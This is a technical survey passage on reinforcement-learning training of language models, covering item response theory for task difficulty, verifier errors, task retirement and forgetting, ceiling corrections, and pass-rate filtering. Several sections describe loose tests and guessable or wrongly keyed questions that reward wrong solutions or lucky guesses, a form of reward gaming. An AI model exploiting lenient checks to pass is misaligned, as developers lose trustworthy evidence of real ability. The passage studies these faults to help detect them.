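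Verifier errors often cluster within groups of rollouts. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured them in 24,998 groups of eight rollouts and found a correlation of 0.53 between errors in the same group. At that correlation, eight rollouts provide only as much evidence about the error rate as 1.7 independent ones. Differences in problem difficulty may explain some of the correlation.

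The effect of a 10% verifier error rate on a pool of mastered tasks depends on how the errors cluster. If the verifier rejects one right answer in ten at random, every task keeps producing noisy mixed groups. If it rejects every right answer on a tenth of the tasks, perhaps because their answers are fractions that it can't parse, all groups are uniform and the affected tasks look impossibly hard. If it rejects only some ways of writing an answer, the mixed groups carry a signal about formatting, and the policy can learn to avoid the rejected forms.

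### How the informative items change as a model improves

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, studied how item information changes during training. They fitted the two-parameter model to the results of 102 language models on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, then simulated a run of 50 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) in which ability rose steadily from −7 to 7. The most informative items were very easy ones at the start of the run and very hard ones at the end.

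Fluid Benchmarking gives each checkpoint the items that are most informative at its estimated ability, θ, and reports θ instead of accuracy. During the pretraining of OLMo1-7B, the HellaSwag questions chosen by this method became steadily harder as the model improved.

The researchers compared three ways of testing checkpoints from six models on six benchmarks. In the table, rank error is how far a model's predicted rank was from its true rank on another test of the same skill. Fluctuation is how much scores jumped from one checkpoint to the next, relative to the overall change. Lower is better for both.

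| Method | Rank error, 10 items | Rank error, 500 items | Fluctuation, 10 items | Fluctuation, 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, accuracy | 20.0 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 10.2 |
| Random items, θ | 14.1 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| Most informative items, θ | 10.1 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 4.9 |

With 500 items, choosing them by information hardly changed the rank error but halved the fluctuation. It also revealed that OLMo2-7B was still improving over the last 30% of its training, when accuracy on 500 random HellaSwag questions showed no clear upward trend but the ability estimate from 500 chosen questions kept rising.

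A training pool could appear exhausted for the same reason, if most batches come from tasks far below the policy's ability while harder ones are unused. But Hofmann and colleagues evaluated models on the selected items without training on them, so their results support using information to select items for evaluation but don't show whether it helps select tasks for training.

### When uncertain estimates make information vanish

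All of these calculations treat a and b as known. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) examines what happens when they are uncertain. It starts from PSN-IRT, a neural network that produces a single best estimate of each parameter in the four-parameter model, and uses the answers of 12 language models to 29,309 questions from 11 benchmarks. Mandujano Reyes then used the Laplace approximation, a standard technique, to add a probability distribution around the ability and difficulty estimates.

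When Mandujano Reyes used a single estimate of each question's difficulty, many questions seemed to have almost no information (less than 0.0001). Their share ranged from 20.9% at a fairly low ability to 88.0% at the highest ability in the data. Averaging the information over each question's plausible difficulties reduced the share to between 0% and 9.3%.

An item with discrimination a = 4 and difficulty b = 0 has an information of about 0.000002 at ability θ = 4. If its difficulty were 3, the information would be 0.28. When the two difficulties are equally likely, the average is 0.14. Averaging prevents a tester from discarding an item because of a difficulty estimate that may be wrong, though it doesn't make the item any better.

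The averaged version was more useful for choosing items than single estimates, but no better than random selection. With 1,000 questions scored by accuracy, its agreement with the ranking from the full set was 0.87 (1 would be perfect), compared with 0.69 for single estimates and about 0.89 for random selection. This was a weak test of either method because the full-set ranking came from the same fitted model, which made it easy to recover. The models' abilities were also uncertain, and only 2 of the 66 pairs of models had a clear order.

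### Who takes the test when there is only one policy?

Rearranging the two-parameter formula gives

log(p / (1 − p)) = a(θ − b)

For one policy at one moment, the left side gives only one number per task, which isn't enough to determine both a and b. A pass rate of 0.88 fits either a task with a = 1 that is two units easier than the policy's ability or a task with a = 2 that is one unit easier. Both tasks produce mixed groups 64% of the time. After the policy gains one more unit of ability, the share of mixed groups falls to 32% for the first task and 14% for the second. A developer needs results from test-takers of different abilities to tell such tasks apart in advance.

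Public leaderboards are one source of the answers needed to estimate task difficulty. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) used recorded answers from between 4,354 and 5,870 models per dataset to estimate Rasch difficulties for six datasets, then sorted the tasks in each dataset into ten levels of difficulty. Qwen3 models, whose answers were not used in the estimates, scored lower at each harder level. Difficulty estimates can therefore apply to new models, at least on average over many tasks.

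Results from other models can't be used to calibrate the difficulty of tasks that none of those models solves. Hofmann and colleagues point out that these tasks all receive the same maximum difficulty, so the scale can't distinguish the harder ones from the easier ones for a stronger policy. A frontier policy may have no stronger models whose results could be used to calibrate them.

Earlier checkpoints of the same policy, or other models trained from the same starting point, may be closer substitutes. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) compared 18 models trained from two starting models, mostly by reinforcement learning. It took test problems that the starting model rarely solved and examined which ones improved. Independent runs from the same starting model agreed so well that a perfect predictor could have reached a correlation of about 0.9 with their average gains. Gains correlated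 at only 0.25 between the two starting models.

Existing runs also helped to predict new ones. The gains of one earlier model correlated with those of a new run at 0.52 for one starting model and 0.34 for the other. The correlations were lower for the best signal from the starting model itself (0.36 and 0.17) and for the pass rate of a larger model (0.38 and 0.22). A single set of problem difficulties for all models would miss much of this pattern, because the problems that improve depend on the starting model. But a model that nobody has trained before has no earlier runs to draw on.

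Li and colleagues avoid the need for other test-takers by changing the task. Their method, SEELE, gives the policy the beginning of a worked solution as a hint, and a longer hint makes the problem easier. Over several rounds of rollouts, it fits a three-parameter curve of pass rate against hint length, then picks the length that should give a pass rate of 50%. The steepness of this curve isn't the task's discrimination, since it also depends on how much each part of the solution helps. SEELE beat GRPO by 10.0 points on average over six mathematics benchmarks, but it also trains the policy to imitate the hints, so we can't attribute the whole gain to the fitted curve.

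### Do the data support discrimination?

The two-parameter model is worth using only if tasks differ in discrimination and developers can estimate the differences. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested this with up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. A likelihood-ratio test, which checks whether extra parameters improve the fit by more than chance would, rejected the Rasch model on all eight. Fitted discriminations varied about tenfold within each benchmark.

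Two common criteria for choosing between models gave different results, however. AIC, which adds a penalty of 2 for each extra parameter, selected the two-parameter model on every benchmark. BIC, which here adds about 5, selected Rasch on seven. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues favour the two-parameter model and attribute the BIC result to its heavy penalty. The guessing parameter improved AIC on only one benchmark, and the slip parameter on none. These results don't show that guessing and slips are rare in training pools, since most of these benchmarks require free-form answers and about 170 models are too few to estimate so many parameters well.

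The same study also shows how unreliable discrimination estimates for individual items can be. The researchers split the models into two halves, found the 25 most discriminating items in one half, and re-estimated their discrimination in the other. These items kept only 28% of their fitted discrimination on one benchmark and 38% on another. Adding prior assumptions that pull extreme values toward the middle raised the figures to 68% and 76%. With only 29 models, Sharma and colleagues estimated discriminations above 5 for between 14% and 26% of items, and capped them at 5. An item that happens to separate the stronger models perfectly from the weaker ones has no finite best estimate of discrimination.

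*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared translated versions of the same benchmarks and found that difficulty was substantially more stable than discrimination. But difficulty still carried over only moderately between languages in the two-parameter model, with average rank correlations of 0.48 on a mathematics benchmark and 0.47 on a general knowledge one.

Tasks therefore differ in discrimination, but a developer with a few dozen test-takers can't tell with much confidence which tasks discriminate most. With so little data, the Rasch model is a reasonable default, and under it, selecting tasks for maximum information is equivalent to selecting tasks solved about half the time.

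### One ability, or several?

Rasch and two-parameter models assume that a single θ determines success on every task, so a language model with a higher θ must have a better chance on all of them. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* gives a counterexample. Two language models with 70 billion parameters each differed by only seven correct answers out of 5,761, but one was better at questions about adjective order and the other at logical deduction.

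How much this matters depends on the pool. Sharma and colleagues found that one general ability dominated performance on their questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and that the eight subject labels explained no more variation than chance would. Their sample could have missed small differences between subjects. On the safety benchmarks, by contrast, a single factor explained 47% of the variation between models and three explained 77%. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so no single score could represent skill at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

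Training is a stricter test than evaluation of the assumption that a single θ governs success. If the assumption held, any training that raised θ would improve results at every difficulty. Kordi and colleagues trained models on one difficulty level at a time and found that the gains were largest at neighbouring levels and shrank with distance, and that models sometimes did worse than before at distant levels. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates given answers, so reinforcement learning may spread its gains differently. Still, a policy that has mastered the easy part of a pool hasn't necessarily made equal progress on the rest.

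### A test that changes the person taking it

Kim, Ahn and Min's proof assumes that ability, θ, stays constant during the test and that responses are independent once the questions are fixed. Rollouts in one group roughly meet these conditions because the software samples them separately from the same policy, but rollouts from different training steps don't, because each update changes the policy.

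Training can also change the difficulty of the items. In the 20-pass run on MATH described earlier, success on the training problems kept rising after accuracy on held-out problems had levelled off. In item response theory terms, the practised problems became easier for this policy while its ability, θ, stayed about the same. Psychometricians have the same worry about leaked test questions and retire them, but a training program reuses its tasks on purpose.

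Testing and training also have different goals. A tester can stop once the standard error is small enough, but a policy whose ability is known precisely may still have much to learn from half-solved tasks. A response can also be very informative about ability without teaching the policy anything that carries over to other problems. In Duan's results, among problems that the starting models rarely solved, the initial pass rate correlated only weakly with later gains (0.19 for one starting model and 0.29 for the other). These were test problems, so the result concerns where improvement appears, not which tasks caused it.

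Because of these changes, difficulties estimated before a run become less accurate as it goes on. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) instead defines a task's difficulty as one minus the current policy's pass rate and remeasures it at successive checkpoints. This keeps the estimates up to date, but a task's difficulty can fall either because the policy has become more able or because it has memorised the task.

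## How can a solved task, a hard task and a faulty task be told apart?

The rewards in a uniform group aren't enough to identify its cause. Eight successes may come from mastery, luck or a verifier that accepts wrong answers. Eight failures may come from a task that is too hard for now or from a wrong answer key. None of these groups changes the policy, but the right treatment for the task depends on the cause. A mastered task can be removed from the pool, a hard one should stay until the policy improves, and a faulty one needs repair or removal.

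### How much eight rollouts reveal

Suppose a developer knows nothing about a task and starts with a uniform prior, which treats every pass rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If eight rollouts out of eight succeed, Bayes' rule gives each pass rate p a probability density proportional to p⁸. This distribution has a mean of 0.90 and a 5th percentile of 0.72. The developer would need 58 successes in a row to be 95% sure that the pass rate is above 0.95. Eight failures out of eight leave as much uncertainty, with a mean of 0.10 and a 95th percentile of 0.28, so the policy may still solve the task one time in four.

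This matters most when a rule retires a task after one unanimous group. If a task has a constant pass rate of 0.8, all eight rollouts succeed on 17% of visits. The rule therefore removes about half of such tasks within four visits, although most of their groups would still have been mixed. At a pass rate of 0.9, it removes 89% of tasks within four visits. Waiting for two unanimous groups in a row lowers the chance of wrongly retiring the 0.8 task to 3% per pair of visits, but it requires eight more rollouts on every task the policy has mastered.

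The uniform prior may be too pessimistic, because real pools often have few tasks with intermediate pass rates. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to fix software bugs. In the first 127 updates on a pool of 3,606 tasks, 51.6% of rollouts belonged to unanimous groups, 36 times the share that would occur if every task had the same pass rate. The model solves most tasks in such a pool either nearly always or nearly never. If the prior instead has most of its weight near 0 and 1, as a beta distribution with both parameters at 0.2 does, the average pass rate after eight successes rises from 0.90 to 0.98. How far a developer can trust a unanimous group therefore depends on the other tasks in the pool.

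### Permanent retirement and the average reward

The main Arctic-SWE runs trained two models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, on 7,500 bug-fixing tasks, using groups of eight rollouts per task. A rollout earned a reward of 1 if the software's tests passed afterwards. The first time all eight rollouts succeeded, the training program retired the task and never checked it again during the run. By step 350, it had retired 44% of the tasks for the smaller model and 41% for the larger one.

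Retiring solved tasks makes the average reward on sampled tasks, the usual measure of progress, hard to interpret. Suppose a policy always solves 50 tasks in a pool of 100 and solves the other 50 in 40% of rollouts. Its average reward is 0.70. Retiring the 50 solved tasks lowers the average to 0.40, even though the policy hasn't changed.

To correct for this, Liu and colleagues count every retired task as if it still earned a reward of 1. With D tasks in the original pool, m of them retired, and an average reward of r̄ on the live tasks, the eviction-adjusted reward is

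(m + (D − m) r̄) / D

In the example, this gives (50 + 50 × 0.40) / 100 = 0.70 again. But if the policy later solves the retired tasks only 85% of the time, the formula still gives 0.70, while the true average is 0.625.

Something like this happened to the smaller model. Its accuracy on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports that it didn't train on, peaked at step 250 and then fell.

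| Smaller model | Step 250 | Step 450 | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pool retired | 35.3% | 48.0% | |
| Average reward on live tasks | 0.437 | 0.258 | −41% |
| Eviction-adjusted reward | 0.636 | 0.614 | −3.4% |
| Held-out accuracy | 64.2% | 55.6% | −13.4% |

The plain average exaggerated the decline because easy tasks kept being retired. The adjusted reward barely showed the decline because it included retired tasks, which the program counted as still solvable by the model. These tasks contributed 0.48 of the 0.614 reported at step 450.

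### Luck or forgetting?

Trouble among the retired tasks had two likely explanations. The program might have retired many tasks after a lucky group of rollouts, or the model might have mastered them and then forgotten them. Liu and colleagues took 300 tasks from each of the pool's three sources, all retired by step 350, and ran four new rollouts on each with the step-350 weights frozen. They then tested the same tasks with the step-500 model. Scores would be low at both steps if the tasks had been retired by luck, but would fall from high at step 350 to lower at step 500 if the model had forgotten them. The table gives the average rewards.

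| Source of retired tasks | Smaller model, step 350 | Smaller model, step 500 | Larger model, step 350 | Larger model, step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 0.952 | 0.851 | 0.973 | 0.968 |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 0.946 | 0.845 | 0.963 | 0.951 |
| Scale-SWE | 0.968 | 0.852 | 0.970 | 0.967 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that luck was not the problem, since tasks retired by luck would have pass rates of around 0.8 or 0.9. That is right for the retired tasks as a whole, but a minority could still have been retired by luck. On R2E-Gym, the smaller model had an average pass rate of 0.952 on the retired tasks at step 350 and solved 86.7% of them in all four rollouts. Both figures would result if it always solved four fifths of the tasks and solved the remaining fifth about three times in four. Tasks also had few chances to be retired by luck in this run, because 350 updates of 16 groups each train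 on 5,600 groups, fewer than one for each task in the pool. A smaller pool that a policy goes through dozens of times would lose many more tasks to luck.

The drop of about 0.10 between the two steps is clear evidence of forgetting, since only the weights had changed. Part of what the model forgot was how to produce valid output. In these runs, a malformed or cut-off response earns −1, and the number of such responses on the R2E-Gym tasks rose from 3 to 28 out of 1,200. If all 25 extra responses would otherwise have been successes, they account for about 0.04 of the drop.

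The larger model forgot almost nothing, although it had retired nearly as much of its pool and largely the same tasks. Retiring tasks therefore isn't enough to cause forgetting. Liu and colleagues suspect that the smaller model lacks the capacity to keep its old skills while it learns the remaining hard tasks. This is still a hypothesis, since the comparison covers one run of each model.

The probe results can also be used to roughly correct the adjusted reward. The probe found values for retired tasks of roughly 0.95 at step 350 and 0.85 at step 500. Counting retired tasks at 0.95 for step 250 and 0.85 for step 450 changes the adjusted reward at those steps to 0.62 and 0.54. This 12% fall is close to the 13.4% fall in held-out accuracy.

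Item response theory would not have removed the need for such a check. If task difficulties stay fixed, an ability estimate based on the live tasks can be compared across steps even as the pool changes, but it only predicts performance on the retired tasks. Testing 100 randomly chosen retired tasks directly, with one rollout each, takes fewer rollouts than a single Arctic-SWE update, which uses 128. If the average pass rate is near 0.95, this test estimates it with a standard error of about 0.02.

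### Statistical corrections for a ceiling

*Robustness of statistical methods* (Šimkovic, Träuble and Hutson, 2019) distinguishes censoring, which records values beyond a limit at the limit, from truncation, which discards them. The average reward over live tasks resembles a truncated sample because solved tasks drop out of it, while the adjusted reward resembles a censored sample because it still counts them, at the maximum value. However, a perfect test score can understate the person's true score, whereas a reward of 1 for a retired task can overstate its true pass rate.

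The standard correction for censored scores is the Tobit model, which the economist James Tobin introduced in 1958. It assumes that each person has a true score drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that the test records any true score above the maximum b as b. A score below b contributes to the likelihood through the normal density at that score. A score of b contributes the probability that a true score reaches b or goes beyond it:

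1 − Φ((b − μ) / σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Fitting the model means finding the μ and σ that make all the scores, including the perfect ones, most likely.

Suppose 16% of a class got full marks in the autumn and 50% did in the spring. If true scores were normally distributed with the same standard deviation both times, the true average rose from one standard deviation below the maximum to the maximum. The average recorded score rose by only 0.68 standard deviations, because the test could not record any improvement above the maximum.

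Even a modest ceiling can distort results badly. Wang and Li simulated before-and-after tests with a medium-sized true improvement and 10% of the first scores at the maximum. Ignoring the ceiling understated the improvement by about 15%, or by 44% when the true scores were also more spread out on the second test. The Tobit model came within a few percent of the true improvement in both cases. Wang and Li also analysed real data from 96 young adults who recalled lists of 12 words. A third had a perfect score on one occasion, and 42% did on a later one. The recorded averages differed by 0.18 words, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.094), while the Tobit model estimated a significant difference of 0.38 words (p = 0.045).

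The correction assumes that the unobserved true scores are normally distributed, and Wang and Li warn that estimates may suffer if they aren't. Small samples are also a problem. In a more complex regression, with 50 or 100 people and 30% of scores at the ceiling, the usual fitting method failed to reach a solution in up to 18% of simulated data sets, and also on the word-recall data. Bayesian fitting reached a solution, but with 50 people its estimates were off by up to 20%.

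A Tobit model can also overcorrect. In *Analysis of change in patient-reported outcome measures with floor and ceiling effects*, Sayers, Whitehouse and colleagues (2020) studied a questionnaire that scores hip patients from 0 to 48. They simulated patients before and after surgery and estimated how much the benefit of surgery depended on body mass index. The multilevel Tobit model in the table uses three measurements per patient and gives each patient a separate starting point and rate of change.

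| Simulated study | True effect | Ignoring the limits | Simple Tobit on the change in score | Multilevel Tobit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight groups alike before surgery | −3 | −1.36 | −3.04 | −3.03 |
| Weight groups differ before surgery | −3 | −0.26 | −3.78 | −3.04 |
| Weight groups differ, no true effect | 0 | 1.10 | −0.72 | −0.01 |

The simple Tobit model works when the groups start out alike, as in a randomised trial. When they don't, it overestimates real effects and indicates effects where none exist. The multilevel version avoids this, but it needs the third measurement to separate measurement error from real differences in change. Sayers and colleagues recommend using a measure without a ceiling where possible. The same caution applies when comparing training methods, because two runs from the same checkpoint resemble the trial in the first row, while runs from models of different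 strength resemble the other two rows.

Pass rates fit the Tobit model poorly. The model describes a hard ceiling, where scores are exact up to a limit they cannot exceed. Šimkovic and colleagues concentrate on soft ceilings, where equal gains in the underlying quantity raise the score less and less as it nears the maximum. The S-shaped curves of item response theory have soft ceilings. On a Rasch item, raising a pass rate from 0.95 to 0.99 takes 1.65 units of ability, about as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.84. But a Tobit model would treat both 0.95 and 0.99 as exact because neither is at the limit.

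None of these corrections can restore the training signal. If a Tobit model estimated the true quality of a perfect rollout at 1.3 and the software used that as the reward, all eight rollouts in a group of successes would still get the same reward. A better estimate of ability can only help a developer compare checkpoints or choose tasks.

### Wrong keys among the failures

A few faulty tasks that hardly matter at the start of a run can account for most of the policy's failures by the end. Suppose 30 tasks in a pool of 1,000 have a wrong answer key, and the policy fails all 30. While it also fails 500 sound tasks, the faulty ones make up about 6% of its failures. Once it fails only 20 sound tasks, they make up 60%. If the program retires every task the policy solves, 50 tasks then remain, and the policy can pass 30 of them only by giving a wrong answer.

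A wrong answer key wastes computation but does little other harm while every rollout fails. It does more damage when a rollout happens to match it. Suppose the key lists 35 for the café problem from earlier, whose correct answer is 25. If seven rollouts answer 25 and one makes the subtraction error that leads to 35, GRPO gives the wrong rollout an advantage of +2.65 and each correct rollout −0.38, which trains the policy to make that error more often.

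A weak model makes that error more often than a strong one, so it passes this task more often. Psychometricians call this negative discrimination. In the two-parameter model, the discrimination parameter a is negative, so the pass probability falls as ability rises. The classical check correlates success on an item with the total score on the other items. A clearly negative correlation is a standard reason to inspect the answer key.

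A developer can get a rough version of this check from just two models. By the two-parameter formula,

log-odds of the strong model − log-odds of the weak model = a(θ_strong − θ_weak)

The bracket on the right is positive, so the strong model does worse exactly when a is negative. Reflection used a filter of this kind for Beam, a large open-weight model for coding and reasoning (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). It removed mathematics and science questions on which a strong model did worse than a weak one, because their reference answers were more likely to be wrong. For web-search questions it was stricter, keeping only those where the strong model's solve rate was at least 12.5 percentage points higher or where the weak model never succeeded. Reflection says it aimed to keep questions that carry a reward signal, and notes that a weak model doing better often points to an answer that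 is plausible but incorrect.

With few rollouts, many sound tasks also fail this test. Suppose each model makes eight attempts at a sound task. If both have a pass rate of 0.5, the strong model scores lower than the weak one 40% of the time. If their pass rates are 0.7 and 0.5, the strong model still scores lower 14% of the time, and lower or the same 28% of the time. A developer with over a million questions to choose from, as Reflection had in mathematics and science, may be able to discard these tasks. With a small pool, it makes more sense to inspect tasks where the order is reversed than to remove them automatically.

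Some wrong keys also go undetected. If the key contains a misprint that no model would produce, both models score zero and there is no reversal. The web-search rule keeps such a question because it keeps every question that the weak model never solves. A wrong key that came from the strong model would also pass, since that model would tend to repeat its mistake. The strong model must also be clearly better than the weak one at the skill being tested, which a higher overall score doesn't guarantee.

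### Hard or broken?

When no rollout succeeds, the wrong answers can help show whether the task is hard or faulty. In one of its pipelines for science questions, Reflection has a model attempt each question several times and grades the attempts with the judge used in training. It then reviews the question, the answer key and the graded attempts together, looking for the following patterns.

| Pattern in the attempts | Diagnosis |
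|---|---|
| Several agree on an answer that contradicts the key | Wrong key |
| The judge rejects attempts that are right under another reading | Ambiguous question |
| Equivalent answers get different grades | Unreliable judge |
| None of these | Genuine difficulty |

All four rows have a pass rate of zero, so these diagnoses need information that the reward leaves out. Reflection also had a model work out answers again with tools, and accepted some questions only if several independent solvers agreed. Agreement doesn't prove an answer is correct, because models can share a misconception. The rule also excludes the hardest sound questions, because solvers disagree on them.

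Other checks don't depend on the policy's ability. For tasks in a computer terminal, Reflection ran two scripts five times each, and required the one containing the reference solution to earn the full reward every time and the one that does nothing to earn zero every time. This catches broken environments and verifiers before training. It can still miss faults that appear only when a model tries a different approach, so Reflection also discarded tasks that a strong model failed on every one of a set number of attempts, while acknowledging that repeated failure doesn't prove a task impossible. With a limit of eight attempts, this would discard about two thirds of the sound tasks that the strong model solves 5% of the time.

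An earlier Arctic-SWE run applied a similar rule during training, retiring a task after three groups in a row (24 rollouts) without a success. A task with a pass rate of 0.05 has a 29% chance of failing all 24. The rule had no clear effect on accuracy, which averaged 53.2% over ten checkpoints with the rule and 53.9% without it. That difference is well within the variation between repeated runs, which is about two points.

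### Guessable answers and loose tests

Faults can also inflate the pass rate. When a policy can only guess the answer to a four-option question, 90% of its groups of eight rollouts still contain both right and wrong answers, so the question looks learnable, like the true-or-false question described earlier. A strong and a weak model should get similar scores by guessing, so comparing them helps only if there are enough rollouts to show that the gap is close to zero.

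Reflection instead removes guessable questions by their form and content, without needing pass rates. Its filter covers yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, questions whose wording offers a short list of candidates, and questions with few possible answers, such as the rank of a matrix. It also covers questions whose answers are unusually common across the pool, such as 0, 1 or π, and questions that a model can answer by reciting a definition. Reflection warns that rewarding lucky guesses teaches the policy to guess in its reasoning instead of deriving the answer, which keeps it from learning to reason at greater length. However, the filter also discards sound questions, since a yes-or-no question can require a long proof.

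In programming, the equivalent problem is a test suite that accepts wrong solutions. Before training, Liu and colleagues audited 17,861 tasks that had passed the usual check that the tests fail on the original code and pass with the reference fix. For each task, a language model wrote plausible but wrong code changes, as well as correct ones that differed from the reference, and ran them through the scorer used in training. On 30.0% of tasks, a wrong change earned the full reward, so the tests were too loose. The tests were judged too strict on 17.6% of tasks, where a correct change earned nothing. The true share of loose tests may be higher, because the model may have missed wrong changes that would have passed.

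Loose tests make unsolved tasks look solved. Liu and colleagues strengthened the tests of 4,889 such tasks, then trained one model with the original tests and another with the stronger ones. By step 250, the program had retired 40.9% of the pool under the original tests but only 29.0% under the stronger ones. Yet the model trained with the stronger tests did better on held-out problems, reaching 59.1% by step 200, while the other had reached at most 55.5% by step 350. Liu and colleagues therefore attribute the extra retirements to wrong solutions that the original tests had accepted.

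In another experiment, they compared 7,500 tasks that had passed the audit, some with rewritten descriptions, with 7,500 that had failed it. By step 250, the program had retired 35.3% of the accepted tasks and 23.8% of the rejected ones, and the model trained on the accepted tasks scored higher on held-out problems at all five checkpoints they compared. Many of the rejected tasks were probably impossible to master as written. A high retirement rate can thus reflect either real learning or lenient tests, and only held-out results or an audit of the verifier can show which. The size of the benefit is hard to generalize to ordinary pools, because the audit had rejected every task in the comparison pool.

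## How do developers filter tasks by pass rate, and does it help?

Developers filter tasks by pass rate, removing those the policy nearly always solves and usually those it never solves, either once before training or continually during it. In controlled experiments with small models, the best filters have raised average benchmark scores by about two to four points. Filtering also uses up rollouts and can narrow the range of skills in the task pool. Researchers disagree about whether tasks the policy solves about half the time are the best to keep.

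### Filtering before training

The simplest method filters tasks once, before training. The developer generates several rollouts per task with the starting checkpoint and removes tasks with too many or too few successes. With eight rollouts per task, filtering a million tasks takes eight million rollouts, none of which updates the policy.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a report on a model with 550 billion parameters, describes training a specialist in competitive programming on filtered problems. NVIDIA started from a model that was already good at reasoning, ran it eight times on each problem, and removed the problems it solved every time, which left about 3,500. Training on these raised the score on LiveCodeBench v6, a programming benchmark, by 2.4 points over the starting model. This shows that a few thousand hard problems can improve a strong model, but not that they work better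 than the unfiltered set.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, which describes a model with about a trillion parameters, measured difficulty using four other models of different strengths. These models attempted each science and mathematics problem several times, and Microsoft AI sorted the problems into difficulty brackets by pass rate. The full set had more than 5 million problems, and the hardest part had more than 550,000. With several models, a developer can rank problems that the starting policy never solves, as long as one of the stronger models sometimes solves them.

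### How Beam's task pool changed

Reflection filtered tasks on a larger scale for Beam. It collected several million from public sources, vendors and its own generation pipelines, then cut them to nearly one million. It considered a task too hard if all or most of the attempts in a group earned zero reward, and too easy if all or most earned full marks. It also removed mathematics and science questions that the initial checkpoint often solved with a low thinking budget, which limits how much the model can write before answering. The model would probably find these questions even easier with a larger budget, so testing them with a low one saves computation. The overall cut doesn't show how many tasks were too easy, because Reflection also removed faulty and guessable ones.

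Even this pool became much easier during training, which a filter that runs only once can't prevent. The model reliably solved about 10% of the competitive-programming problems at the start and about 70% by the end. If every group on a reliably solved problem were uniform, more than two thirds of the rollouts on this part of the pool would have carried no signal about correctness by the end of the run.

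Reflection therefore kept revising the pool, analysing rollouts and filtering again after each round of experiments. It changed the mixture of tasks five times during the final run. When the run was 83% complete, it added a harder set of software engineering tasks. The model scored 35% on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, shortly before this change and 41% at the end of the run. The harder tasks may have helped, but scores were already rising before they were added.

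### Replacing uniform groups during training

The software can also filter tasks at every training step, so that the selection keeps up with the policy. It generates a group of rollouts for each task, discards groups whose rollouts all received the same reward, and draws more tasks until the batch is full. Yu and colleagues call this dynamic sampling in their 2025 training recipe, DAPO. The policy then gets the same number of mixed groups at every step, no matter how many of its tasks are saturated.

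If a share u of groups is uniform, the software has to generate an average of 1/(1 − u) groups for each one it keeps. When 44% of groups are uniform, this is 1.8, which matches the 80% increase in rollout computation that He and colleagues measured. At 70% it is 3.3, and at 90% it is 10. Dynamic sampling therefore needs little extra computation early in a run, but much more as the policy masters the pool.

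Developers can save compute by stopping early on unpromising tasks. Microsoft AI trains on groups of 128 rollouts but first generates only 16. If between 5% and 80% of these succeed, it generates the full group, and otherwise it drops the task. It then trains on the full group only if the group's pass rate is between 10% and 80%.

The early check is good at catching mastered tasks. It rejects a task with a true pass rate of 0.95 more than 99% of the time, using 16 rollouts instead of the full group of 128. It works less well on very hard tasks. At a true pass rate of 0.05, about 56% of tasks get through because at least one of the 16 rollouts succeeds. Nearly all of these then fall below the 10% minimum, so the software wastes 128 rollouts on each.

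Microsoft AI's limits also exclude some groups with mixed rewards. In a group of 128, a task with a pass rate of 0.85 has about 19 failures, which would be plenty for an update, but the filter usually removes it. The filter keeps tasks with a pass rate of 0.15, even though their rewards have the same variance. The policy therefore spends more of its training on tasks that it usually fails.

Time limits can also unintentionally filter tasks by difficulty. In Beam's training, the median rollout took about 12 minutes, but about 2% took more than an hour. Reflection discarded rollouts that exceeded a deadline and kept a group only if enough of its rollouts had finished. Microsoft AI notes that the longest rollouts typically come from the hardest problems. A deadline may therefore remove hard tasks that the policy could have solved with more time, even when the pass-rate filter would have kept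 them.

### Difficulty pools and staged curricula

Developers can use a task less often without removing it. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 106-billion-parameter model on problems sorted into easy, normal and hard pools by their observed solve rates. The developers control how many problems each training step draws from each pool. The software also discards groups of attempts that all succeed or all fail, so every update still comes from groups with both successes and failures.

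For example, a batch of 64 tasks might contain 8 easy, 48 normal and 8 hard ones. The easy tasks would seldom produce mixed groups, but they would show whether the policy still solves them. The hard tasks would give the policy a chance to find a first success. Sorting needs no extra rollouts, because the software can use results from training. However, a task's label goes out of date if the software rarely draws that task.

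A staged curriculum changes the mix of training tasks in stages, usually from easy to hard. The developer can schedule the changes in advance or base them on training results. When training a model to specialize in using computer terminals, NVIDIA measured the tasks' pass rates again whenever accuracy stopped rising. This takes fewer rollouts than measuring at every step, but the policy may train on many tasks it has already mastered between measurements.

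### Does keeping half-solved tasks help?

Accounts of large training runs can't show whether filtering helps, because each run combined many design choices. Bae and colleagues tested the filter separately. They briefly trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 1,100 worked solutions, then ran GRPO on mathematics problems with different limits on the pass rate. The software replaced rejected problems so that every update used 16 problems with 16 rollouts each. They repeated three of the runs with a 7-billion-parameter model.

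The table shows the average score on five mathematics benchmarks. The last column gives the calculated number of groups the software would have to generate for each one it keeps if the pool's pass rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1.

| Pass rates kept | Successes allowed out of 16 | 3B model | 7B model | Groups generated per group kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0–16 | 26.3 | 39.6 | 1.0 |
| Above 0 and below 1 | 1–15 | 27.3 | 39.9 | 1.1 |
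| 0.1 to 0.9 | 2–14 | 28.4 | | 1.3 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 4–12 | 29.8 | | 1.9 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 5–11 | 30.1 | 41.8 | 2.4 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 7–9 | 29.9 | | 5.7 |

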